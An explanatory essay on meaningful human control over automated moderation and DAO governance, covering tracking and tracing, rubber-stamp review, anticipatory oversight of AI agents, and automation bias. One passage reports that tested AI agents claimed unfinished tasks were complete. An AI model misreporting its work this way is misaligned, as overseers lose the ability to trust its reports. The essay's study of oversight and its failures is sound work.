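# Meaningful human control over key decisions in algorithmically governed online communities

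## What is an algorithmically governed online community, and which of its decisions matter most?

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to make, apply or enforce a group's rules. In an algorithmically governed online community, programs do some of the work that moderators, administrators or voting members would otherwise do by hand, such as removing posts, suspending accounts, counting votes and paying out shared money. The idea predates the current generation of AI. *Algorithmic governance*, a survey in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, identifies the idea's direct predecessor as the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which means that software regulates behaviour, as law, markets and social norms do. The survey also argues that economic, cultural and political circumstances shape what the software does, so algorithms are not an outside force that rules people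 single-handedly.

Human control over a system is meaningful when the system responds to the relevant people's reasons and its actions trace back to someone who understands it and can answer for it. Having a person somewhere in the process is therefore not enough to keep members in charge. No community can give this much attention to everything its software does, so it has to know which decisions deserve it.

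### Three settings

Volunteers run English Wikipedia almost entirely by themselves. Its editors settle major questions in open discussions that any user can join, and they choose administrators through a public procedure called Request for Adminship. Bots tag, archive and repair pages in the background. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) points out that the wiki software contains only permissions for different kinds of user. People hold the discussions and votes by custom and carry them out by hand, with some help from the bots.

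A neighbourhood group on Facebook also has volunteer administrators, who admit newcomers, write local rules and delete posts. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses software to enforce its own rules on the same posts. That software can remove posts the administrators were willing to keep, or suspend the whole group. Subreddits, the topic forums that make up the discussion site Reddit, fall somewhere between Wikipedia and Facebook groups. Volunteer moderators run each one, but the company can override them.

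A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) and usually governs them by vote. These programs, called smart contracts, run as written once their conditions are met. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, has a DAO whose token holders vote on proposals in proportion to their holdings. A successful proposal can change the exchange's settings or pay out money without an officer's signature. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) places DAOs close to older online communities, especially open-source software projects. DAOs handle larger sums, however. ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news outlet, counts more than 12,000 DAOs managing roughly $28 billion. Despite the word "autonomous", most of the ten DAOs examined in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations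 (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) needed third-party services to operate.

### The software, and whether it repeats itself

The simplest software applies a fixed rule. Reddit's AutoModerator acts on every post that meets conditions written by a subreddit's moderators. They can, for instance, have it remove any post that contains a link and comes from an account less than a day old. The rule treats identical posts from identical accounts the same way, which makes it easy to test. It also makes the rule easy to get around, because a spammer who learns the condition can wait a day.

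Smart contracts are repeatable in the same way, because all the computers that keep the ledger must arrive at the same result. Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2024), in *Do You Need a DAO?*, list this determinism among the advantages of using them, but it guarantees only consistency. Sharma and colleagues recount how The DAO, an early investment fund, lost $50 million in cryptocurrency to a hack. Its contract ran as written throughout. A contract may also depend on outside facts, such as a price, which it receives through a data feed called an oracle. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, note that the contract cannot verify such inputs from its own records, so whoever selects the feed has some power over what the contract does.

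A classifier scores each item, for example by how likely a post is to break a rule against harassment. People choose the threshold above which the software removes the post or sends it to a moderator. Unless someone retrains the model, the same text gets practically the same score, but moving the threshold can change what the software does with it.

A language model can check a post against a community's rules, written in ordinary language, and generate a reason for its verdict. Its output is usually partly random, so a borderline post may stay up on one run and come down on the next. Operators can reduce the randomness, but rewording the rule can still change the verdict.

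Agents are programs, now usually built around a language model, that take several steps on their own. An agent might read a member's history, look up the discussion behind a rule, and then issue a ban or, in some DAOs, cast a vote for an absent member. A moderator can find out how an AutoModerator rule will treat a certain post by trying it once, but one trial of an agent shows little about how it will act next time, because variation at one step carries over into the next and the material the agent looks up may have changed since the last run.

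### Why communities automate

Volume is the usual reason for automating decisions. Reddit's systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), and cancel nearly 2 million votes a day as inauthentic, according to *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (24matins, 2026). If a person took thirty seconds over each item, the posts and comments would fill 26 eight-hour shifts a day and the votes more than 2,000. A large company could staff the review of posts and comments, but not of votes. These are Reddit's own counts of what its software stopped, and they don't show how many of those posts and votes were genuine. A small forum can have few enough cases for people to review. Discourse, which makes forum software, lists 1,648 items flagged by automation and 2,216 flagged by users on its own discussion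 site, where moderators review flags by hand within an hour.

Speed also matters, because spam does harm while people are looking at it. Reddit's figure of 23 million blocked spam views a day reflects this better than the number of posts does. 24matins describes the response to hate and violence as almost instantaneous.

The workload is hardest on volunteers. Zhang and colleagues say that communities with home-made democratic procedures are rare because running petitions and votes by hand falls on a few people, who burn out and sometimes leave. Individual cases have also become harder. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledged in a post that bots are more difficult to manage now that AI has improved (PPC Land, *Reddit at 21*, 2026). In August 2026 Reddit gave more subreddit moderators access to its AI-powered Rules Hub (Hutchinson, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, 2026).

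DAOs have the opposite problem, because too few people vote. In an October 2026 snapshot of 54 DAOs, Madhwal and colleagues found that votes on recent proposals amounted to a median of 4.3% of the token supply. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average participation rate of 6.3%, against 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. However, *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found participation of about 64% among DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform. It measured this against the voting power of members who had locked up tokens in order to vote, which is a smaller base than the total token supply.

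Members who do not want to read every proposal can lend their votes to a delegate, and software makes this almost effortless. In 2025, median voter participation fell in five of six large DAOs while the number of votes cast rose in all six, according to DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025*, which suggests that more people were voting through delegates. Delegation concentrates power. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues measured, the largest delegate held about 42% of all delegated votes. An AI agent that votes as a delegate moves decisions even further from the members.

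### Applying rules, making rules, and deciding who makes them

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources, used a scheme with three levels of decision. McGinnis (2020) defines them in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*. Operational choice is practical action by people whom the rules authorize, such as a moderator removing a post. Collective choice produces the rules and policies, such as a ban on self-promotion. Constitutional choice determines who may take part in collective choice and by what procedure, such as requiring two-thirds of the members to approve a new rule. Constitutional choices therefore set the terms for collective choices, which set the terms for operational ones. The scheme applies to groups of any size or formality, and *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* extends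 it to clubs, boardrooms and the family dinner table.

Most communities start automating at the lowest level, which looks harmless but can change decisions at higher levels too. Suppose a subreddit's members have agreed to ban self-promotion, and one moderator writes a filter that counts as self-promotion any link to a site that the same account has already posted three times. A potter who answers beginners' questions with links to her own free tutorials now breaks a rule that nobody voted on. The moderator has made a rule while appearing only to apply one. If none of the other moderators can read the filter's code, that moderator has also gained a say over future rules that the others lack, which is a constitutional change that no one decided on. Whoever sets a classifier's threshold is in much the same position.

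Axelsen and colleagues warn that automation in DAOs can leave control with the few people who design and maintain it. Insiders sometimes also have enough votes to control decisions. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which project owners, developers and other contributors held, on average, enough voting power to steer decisions alone in 7.54% of the organizations. On company platforms, members mostly cannot make constitutional-level decisions from the start. Platform software typically gives administrators and moderators broad privileges over everyone else, a model that Zhang and colleagues trace to UNIX file permissions. Members who dislike how a site calculates reputation scores, for example, can petition the company or leave.

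Automation can also move power towards members. To show how, Zhang and colleagues built PolicyKit, a program that works on top of sites such as Reddit and Slack. Members write policies as short scripts, and the program checks each attempted action against them. A policy might, for instance, require a random jury of three to approve any new name for a channel. Changing a policy also needs approval, at first by a simple majority. When people run votes by hand, an administrator has to put the result into effect, whereas PolicyKit does so directly. Members still depend on an existing administrator to grant the program its powers in the first place. A more modest benefit is that writing policies as code makes people spell out what they mean. *Algorithmic governance* observes that software can bring hidden norms into the open once someone discloses it. The potter, for example, could at least read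 the definition that caught her.

### Which decisions are key

A decision is key if it is hard to reverse, affects many members, determines someone's standing in the community, moves shared money, or changes the rules.

| Decision | Hard to reverse? | Wide reach? | Affects standing? | Moves shared money? | Changes rules? | Key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one spam comment | No | No | No | No | No | No |
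| Switching on a filter for all links from new accounts | Partly: lost posts stay unseen | Yes, every newcomer | Indirectly | No | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| Banning a long-standing member for good | Partly: the member may not come back | Usually not | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Paying a grant from a DAO's treasury | Yes | Yes, all who share the treasury | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changing a DAO's voting rules | Often | Yes | Yes, it alters members' say | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |

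Communities most easily overlook decisions about the spam filter. No single removal among Reddit's 25,000 a day would count as key, but the choice of what the software should treat as spam governs all of them. Communities should scrutinize the filter when someone switches it on or changes its threshold. An individual removal can still do lasting harm when timing matters, even if it is reversed. A notice for a Saturday meeting is useless if a moderator doesn't restore it until Monday.

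A DAO that pays $50 for web hosting has moved shared money without deciding anything important, so most groups would set a minimum amount for the money test. Blockchain payments above that minimum are so serious because they are irreversible. Once a smart contract has sent the money, the members depend on the recipient's goodwill to get it back. This is one reason many DAOs impose a timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution.

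Changes to voting rules deserve the most care because they affect every later decision, including any attempt to undo them. One such rule is the quorum, the minimum amount of voting power that must take part for a vote to be valid. Madhwal and colleagues found that the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of the 38 DAOs for which they could make the calculation. Other voters could still defeat that delegate's proposals, but this is little protection where hardly anyone else votes. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum exceeded all the voting power that members had delegated. Those DAOs cannot hold a valid vote, even to lower the quorum, until more members delegate.

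## What makes human control meaningful rather than nominal?

A permanent ban is a key decision because it settles whether someone can remain a member, so a forum might well require a person to approve each one. Suppose a bicycle-repair forum runs a bot that scores members' recent posts for harassment. When a member's score passes a threshold, a volunteer moderator sees the member's name, the score and a button marked "confirm". One evening she confirms forty bans in ten minutes. A person approved every ban, but the outcome would have been the same if the bot had acted alone.

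The debate about autonomous weapons raised the same worry and produced the term "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with moving human control to the centre of the debate by arguing that international law should require it for each individual attack. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" mattered because a soldier who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present but not in control. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that the term still has no universally accepted definition and that some people prefer "appropriate human judgment".

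In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They started from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that led to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in need of help but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement, because the phobia overrides a reason that he accepts. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because he knowingly adopted a random procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same requirements to processes that include machines. In the forum, that process is the combination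 of the bot, the screen and the moderator.

### Tracking and tracing

Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate people from the result. A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would change the system's behaviour.

The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts: the person would not have held it had it been false, and would still hold it in other circumstances where it was true. For the ban bot, this gives two conditions:

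- If this member were not harassing anyone, the bot would not propose a ban.
- If this member were harassing someone, even in other words or in another thread, the bot would propose a ban.

A good record does not prove that a system passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The forum's bot could have the same defect if its developer trained it on past bans and most of the people banned had used one of a dozen insults. The bot would do well on last year's cases, but it would also propose a ban for a woman who quotes an insult in order to report it, and miss the man who follows her from thread to thread making polite remarks about her competence. Moderators can look for such faults by altering test cases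 one detail at a time. The bot's score should change when they alter who is attacking whom, but not when they alter only the vocabulary.

The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts. If a forum decides that a first offence deserves a warning, bans for first offences should stop, but they will continue if the old policy is still in the code. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect systems, including those that work with probabilities. People have to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose, so a bot that sorts threads by topic may be allowed to err more often than one that closes accounts.

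The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a moderator who installed the bot without checking it may have to answer for a ban it issued while she slept.

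Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Imagine that the bot's developer knows the bot cannot distinguish a quoted insult from a real one, but assumes that moderators will catch the difference. The moderator knows that members will blame her for a wrongful ban, but believes that the bot takes context into account. Nobody both understands the bot's weakness and feels responsible for its bans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between weapons programmers and commanders. The forum could fix the problem by teaching the moderator about the bot's weaknesses, which takes less work than rebuilding the bot.

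Neither condition makes a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it serves the commander's reasons and the commander is plainly culpable. By that reasoning, a moderator who tunes the bot to remove her critics is also in control. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues instead that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action whether or not they motivate anyone. The moderator's wish to be rid of her critics explains her action but doesn't justify it, so on this view her bot is not under meaningful human control. The original account is better at identifying whom to blame. Veluwenkamp's is closer to what members want when they ask for control,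 since a bot that faithfully serves a vindictive moderator would not reassure them.

### Reasons close to the action and reasons behind it

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio drew for partly automated cars. Proximal reasons are close to an action in time and narrow in content, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and general, such as the driver's plan to get home safely. They also include values, role commitments and institutional norms. A car can respond to every turn of the wheel and still fail to track the driver's plan, for instance if it keeps going when the driver has stopped watching the road.

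The ban bot tracks the moderator's proximal reasons perfectly, since it closes an account if and only if she clicks. But she may have volunteered because she wanted beginners to feel able to ask basic questions, and the bot doesn't respond to that reason. If most of the forty people she banned were beginners who lost their temper after an expert mocked them, she intended each ban, but together the bans defeated her purpose in volunteering.

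More human intervention therefore doesn't always mean more human control. Suppose the forum's rules require a warning before any ban, and the bot refuses to carry out a ban the moderator has confirmed because the member was never warned. The bot has overridden her decision, but it tracks her commitment to the rules better than an obedient bot would. However, the moderator may have seen something that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, so a forum that lets general reasons prevail over particular ones needs a way to make exceptions.

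### When is a confirmation only a token?

Tracking and tracing are standards for judging a system and give little guidance on how to build one. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four more practical properties from them in *Meaningful human control*. The group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, developed the properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. They did not test whether the properties improve human control, so the properties are best used to look for possible faults.

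The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", a statement of the situations in which it may operate and the values it must respect there. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather that an automated vehicle can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea from what a system can do to what it ought to do. The ban bot can score posts in any thread, but the forum may decide that it ought not to propose bans in threads where members criticize the moderators. People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a score of 0.9 only measures resemblance to past bans and the moderator reads it as a 90% chance of harassment, she will trust it for the wrong reason.

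The third property is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The moderator carries responsibility because her name appears on the ban notice, and she has authority because she may decline to confirm the ban. But she has only fifteen seconds and cannot see the posts, so she lacks the ability to use that authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same criticism of a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. The forum can give the moderator more time and information, or it can stop presenting her as the person who decides.

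The last property is that the system's actions are linked to human decisions in two ways. Whoever sets the bot's threshold should know when setting it that they are responsible for the resulting bans. If a banned member later asks what happened, the forum should be able to find out who set the threshold, who chose the training data and who confirmed the ban. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. The extra demand seems right for a forum, because it doesn't help a banned member that someone is responsible if nobody can identify that person.

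Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, focuses on the working conditions of the person who approves. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people only rubber-stamp a machine's output. One case is Facebook's outsourced moderators, who were badly paid and typically had a few seconds for each item. Software had already selected which complaints reached them. Wagner suggests that the company kept people in the process partly to give the impression of human judgment. Companies can also have a legal motive, since some safeguards apply only to fully automated decisions and a company can avoid them by adding a person. European data protection regulators have responded that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Wagner offers seven criteria for distinguishing meaningful oversight from rubber-stamping, which the following table applies to the ban bot.

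| Criterion | Signs that the click is a token | Signs that it is a real decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The moderator has fifteen seconds per case | She can take as long as the case needs |
| Qualification | Nobody has taught her the rules or the bot's usual errors | She knows both |
| Liability | She takes all the blame for bans she could hardly have prevented | Her share of the blame matches her influence |
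| Support | She reads abuse alone, night after night | Others share the work and help with distressing cases |
| Adaptation | She has to keep pace with the bot's queue | The queue adjusts to her pace |
| Information | She sees a name and a score | She sees the posts, the replies and any earlier warnings |
| Agency | She cannot reject a ban, or almost never does | She can reject bans and regularly does |

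Under the criterion of agency, Wagner is suspicious of reviewers who very rarely disagree with the machine, but the right amount of disagreement depends on how often the machine is wrong. A moderator who rejects two of 200 proposed bans has missed at least 18 errors if 20 of the bans are mistaken, but may have missed none if only two are. The forum therefore needs to estimate the bot's error rate independently of the moderator's decisions. Even a moderator who meets all seven criteria may miss errors, and only experiments can show how many.

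### Approving, watching and setting limits in advance

"Human in the loop" has meant different things in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes serious actions, and to machine learning, where the person's feedback helps train the model. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal definition in which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the result.

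Requiring a moderator's approval and giving her a veto lead to different results when she does nothing. A bot that needs her click bans nobody, while one whose bans take effect after 24 hours unless she vetoes them bans everyone on its list. A required click puts her in the loop however little thought she gives it, but Baum and Laux stress that occupying the right position is not enough for effective oversight.

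Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that her judgment is independent. A moderator who reads the thread before she sees the bot's score can form her own view. One who sees only the excerpts the bot highlighted is less likely to notice what it left out. Both are in the loop, but the first is more likely to catch the bot's errors.

On-the-loop oversight can happen at different times. In synchronous oversight, a moderator watches the bot work and can stop a ban before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, she reviews the log every Sunday and adjusts the bot for the following week. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classes its own setting as asynchronous because people reviewed the system periodically. A Sunday review can't prevent a ban made the previous Tuesday, although the forum can still reinstate the member. In anticipatory oversight,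 people set the system's rules and limits before it acts and revise them after seeing the results. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. One person can fill several of these roles at once. A moderator might approve bans, watch the removal of posts and set the limits for the spam filter.

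Anticipatory oversight becomes more important when an agent replaces the bot. Suppose the forum's agent reads members' histories, sends warnings, hides posts, limits how often people can post and mutes them for a day. If it takes 300 such actions a day and the moderator spends two minutes approving each, she needs ten hours. Baum and colleagues argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of using an agent.

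Their second argument would hold even if the moderator had unlimited time. They imagine a research leader whose AI secretary handles her correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, such as the slot being taken or the topic being peripheral. Over a week, however, most of the refusals fall on students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising students and would reject this pattern, but she couldn't see it in any single refusal. She could see it by reviewing the whole week, but by then the students would have missed their meetings. The forum's agent could similarly mute forty members in a month, each for a defensible reason, and drive away most of those who write English as a second language.

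Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, inspect what the agent did, and revise the agenda repeatedly. The agenda has four kinds of content, which for the forum might look like this:

- Purposes, such as protecting members from harassment without suppressing technical arguments.
- Limits on authority: the agent may hide posts and mute people for a day, but may not ban anyone.
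- Considerations for cases that the rules leave open, for example that abrupt wording may come from a language learner.
- Triggers for calling a person, such as a proposed ban, a dispute that involves a moderator, or a sudden rise in mutes among newcomers.

The triggers reserve human approval for the decisions that most need it. A moderator who receives six proposed bans a week has time to read the threads, which she could not do for 300 small steps a day. The limits and considerations apply her distal reasons to the steps she never sees.

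Baum and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they do not test it on a working system. They recognize that an agenda is only good intentions unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it. They cite tests of live agents in which some reported unfinished tasks as complete, so a moderator inspecting an agent's work cannot rely on the agent's own account. If the available technology cannot support this kind of oversight for a high-risk agent, they would postpone deployment. They also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the agent's conduct even when not at fault, which may be a lot to ask of a volunteer.

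### Whose reasons should the software track?

The research leader can consult her own priorities, but a forum has 5,000 members who disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, so their theory does not settle whose reasons count. They accept that people who disagree about the norms a system should follow may also disagree about whether it meets the tracking condition. Traffic law settles many of these norms for cars, but in a forum the norms are often what members are arguing about.

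Suppose the bot flags a retired mechanic who has answered thousands of questions but mocks beginners as he answers. What the bot should do next depends on whose reasons it should track.

| Whose reasons | Likely result for the mechanic | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of members | He stays, because most members value his answers | The rules follow current opinion, and the few whom he mocks have little protection |
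| The moderators | He goes, because complaints about him fill their evenings | People who know the cases decide, but their convenience can become the rule |
| The affected members | Unclear: the beginners want him gone and he wants to stay | Those with most at stake get a hearing, but they conflict, and beginners who have already left are absent |
| The founding rules | He gets a warning, if the rules forbid personal attacks and require a warning first | Members can predict and contest the result, but the founders bind people who joined later, and someone must still interpret the rules |
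| The platform's owner | Whatever the company's policy prescribes for all its forums | Treatment is more uniform, but members cannot change the policy |

A forum that leaves its bot on the original settings is still choosing whose reasons the bot tracks. A bot trained on past bans tracks, at best, the reasons of the moderators who issued them, some of whom may have left years ago.

Baum and colleagues base their answer on people's roles. A moderator's role gives her reasons to apply the agreed rules evenly and to protect newcomers, and her personal dislike of the mechanic is not among them. This also addresses a difficulty that Veluwenkamp raised. If everyone has a reason to prevent humiliation because it is bad, then a bot that responds to that reason tracks nobody in particular, and tracking cannot help to establish who is responsible. Tying the reason to the moderator's role connects it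 to a particular person. However, the argument works best where one person is in charge. A moderator's role gives her a reason to apply the forum's rule on mockery, but it does not determine what that rule should be when the members split 55 to 45. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people would write different agendas, and they want those affected to be able to contest the result. They add that institutions have to provide the standing and resources for this, because software cannot.

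The most workable approach is probably to give different groups the final say on different decisions. Members would decide by an agreed procedure whether mockery counts as harassment. Moderators would judge whether the mechanic's remarks fit the definition, after hearing from him and from the beginners. The owner would set outer limits, such as compliance with the law. The bot would then follow a rule whose origin everyone knows, and members who lost the vote would know what to campaign against. This still leaves a permanent minority exposed, so the procedure would have to limit what a majority can impose on it.

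A group may agree on its values and still find that they do not settle a case. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) draws on the theory of value and decision theory to argue that the framework's use of reasons has a critical gap. The bicycle forum might value both expertise and kindness but have no common scale for them, so it could not calculate how many good answers make up for one humiliated beginner. The bot still needs a threshold, so somebody has to choose one and take responsibility for a choice that the forum's reasons do not dictate.

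### Does the phrase mean one thing?

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that people use "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious, when it covers many different things. As Liu and Xu describe, he examines the phrase word by word. "Meaningful" may describe the control, the person fit to exercise it, or the things in life that people ought to decide for themselves. The "human" may be a designer, an operator, a government or someone subject to the system's decisions. "Control" may apply to the training data, the inputs, the outputs, or the choice of whether to use AI at all. A company that attends to one of these meanings can neglect the rest. The bicycle forum, for example, might perfect its "confirm" screen without asking whether the bot should read private messages, or whether members can find out which behaviour puts them at risk of a ban.

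Robbins points out that a machine that responded to human moral reasons could satisfy the tracking condition without any person taking part in a particular decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this, because they never required a person to be present at each decision. A system must also satisfy their tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the system and is responsible for it.

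Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed their four properties of meaningful human control partly in response to critics who called the concept ill-defined. Liu and Xu answer the same criticism by treating the concept as a general philosophy of control, which each field has to translate into specific roles and duties. Researchers have also begun to measure it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares objective measures of how drivers interact with a partly automated car with the drivers' own sense of control. The study deliberately considers only the driver, so it avoids the problem a forum faces when different people's reasons conflict.

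These replies make the concept usable once somebody has specified who should control what, and for whose reasons, but they do not remove the ambiguity. This matters for online communities because tracing requires only one suitable person, who need not belong to the community. An engineer at the company that owns the forum could understand the ban bot thoroughly and accept responsibility for it, while the bot followed the company's policy exactly. If the company's reasons are the ones that count, the bot is under meaningful human control, even though none of the 5,000 members has any say in whom it bans.

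## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes of automated systems?

Human reviewers catch some of an automated system's mistakes, but wrong advice from the system often makes them less accurate than they would be with no advice. This is a problem for laws and policies that rely on a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty software. Newer experiments support a milder conclusion, because some reviewers do well on some tasks, and their performance depends heavily on the design of the screen and the choice of cases.

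### What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a moderator's work. Its 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. One group worked without AI help. A second saw a single provision highlighted, with a short reason for it. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. In both assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

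When the AI was wrong, 46% of those who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions took longer with arguments on both sides, at a median of 236 seconds instead of 204.

People were more likely to accept a plausible error, such as "incitement" for a post that was really hate speech, than a provision with no bearing on the post. A moderator can therefore expect to catch the software's absurd mistakes more often than its reasonable-looking ones. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, far more often than a forum would tolerate, and the participants were not moderators, so the difference between the two designs is more informative than the percentages.

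Some errors are also much easier to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that was supposedly from an AI but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules on what to count, even though those rules were on the screen throughout. Moderators apply written rules, so they mostly have to look for errors of this last kind.

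Experienced reviewers catch more of an automated system's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings from a supposed AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

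*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25%. The advice corrected a mistake in another 29, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right.

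*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome. Volunteer moderators know and care about their communities, so they may resist bad suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but the radiologists' results are a reason to test this before relying on it.

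Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Moderators face an extreme version of this problem, because they see the posts that software wrongly flags, but the violations it misses never reach their queue.

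### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than demographics. People who liked AI let more of its errors through. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures.

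People can trust an automated system more because of a signal unrelated to its accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see what each source implied separately. The study set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement carried no information about whether the AI was right. Participants who saw the sources agree still followed the advice more often, while those who saw them disagree did not change their decisions. A moderation screen that shows two filters agreeing could mislead reviewers in the same way, particularly if both filters learned from the same past removals.

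Fading vigilance is a different problem, because a reviewer who has stopped looking closely has no contrary evidence to weigh. Baum and colleagues describe how attention drifts and anomalies become familiar during long monitoring. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in discussing how people check AI drafts, notes that people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. More accurate software can therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. A moderator whose bot is wrong once in 500 cases may go weeks without seeing an error.

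Lack of time makes careful checking impossible, but it doesn't always make reviewers follow bad advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the rate of harmful switches at about 7% but made the resulting estimates worse. A forum that counts only how often its moderators follow bad advice would miss this effect.

A reviewer may also see only the text that the classifier has already scored, in which case she can do little more than repeat its work. She adds more when she knows, for example, that the two members trading insults are old friends. People are more likely to defer to an output that is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Withholding the thread and the member's history therefore leaves the reviewer less informed and more likely to agree with the classifier.

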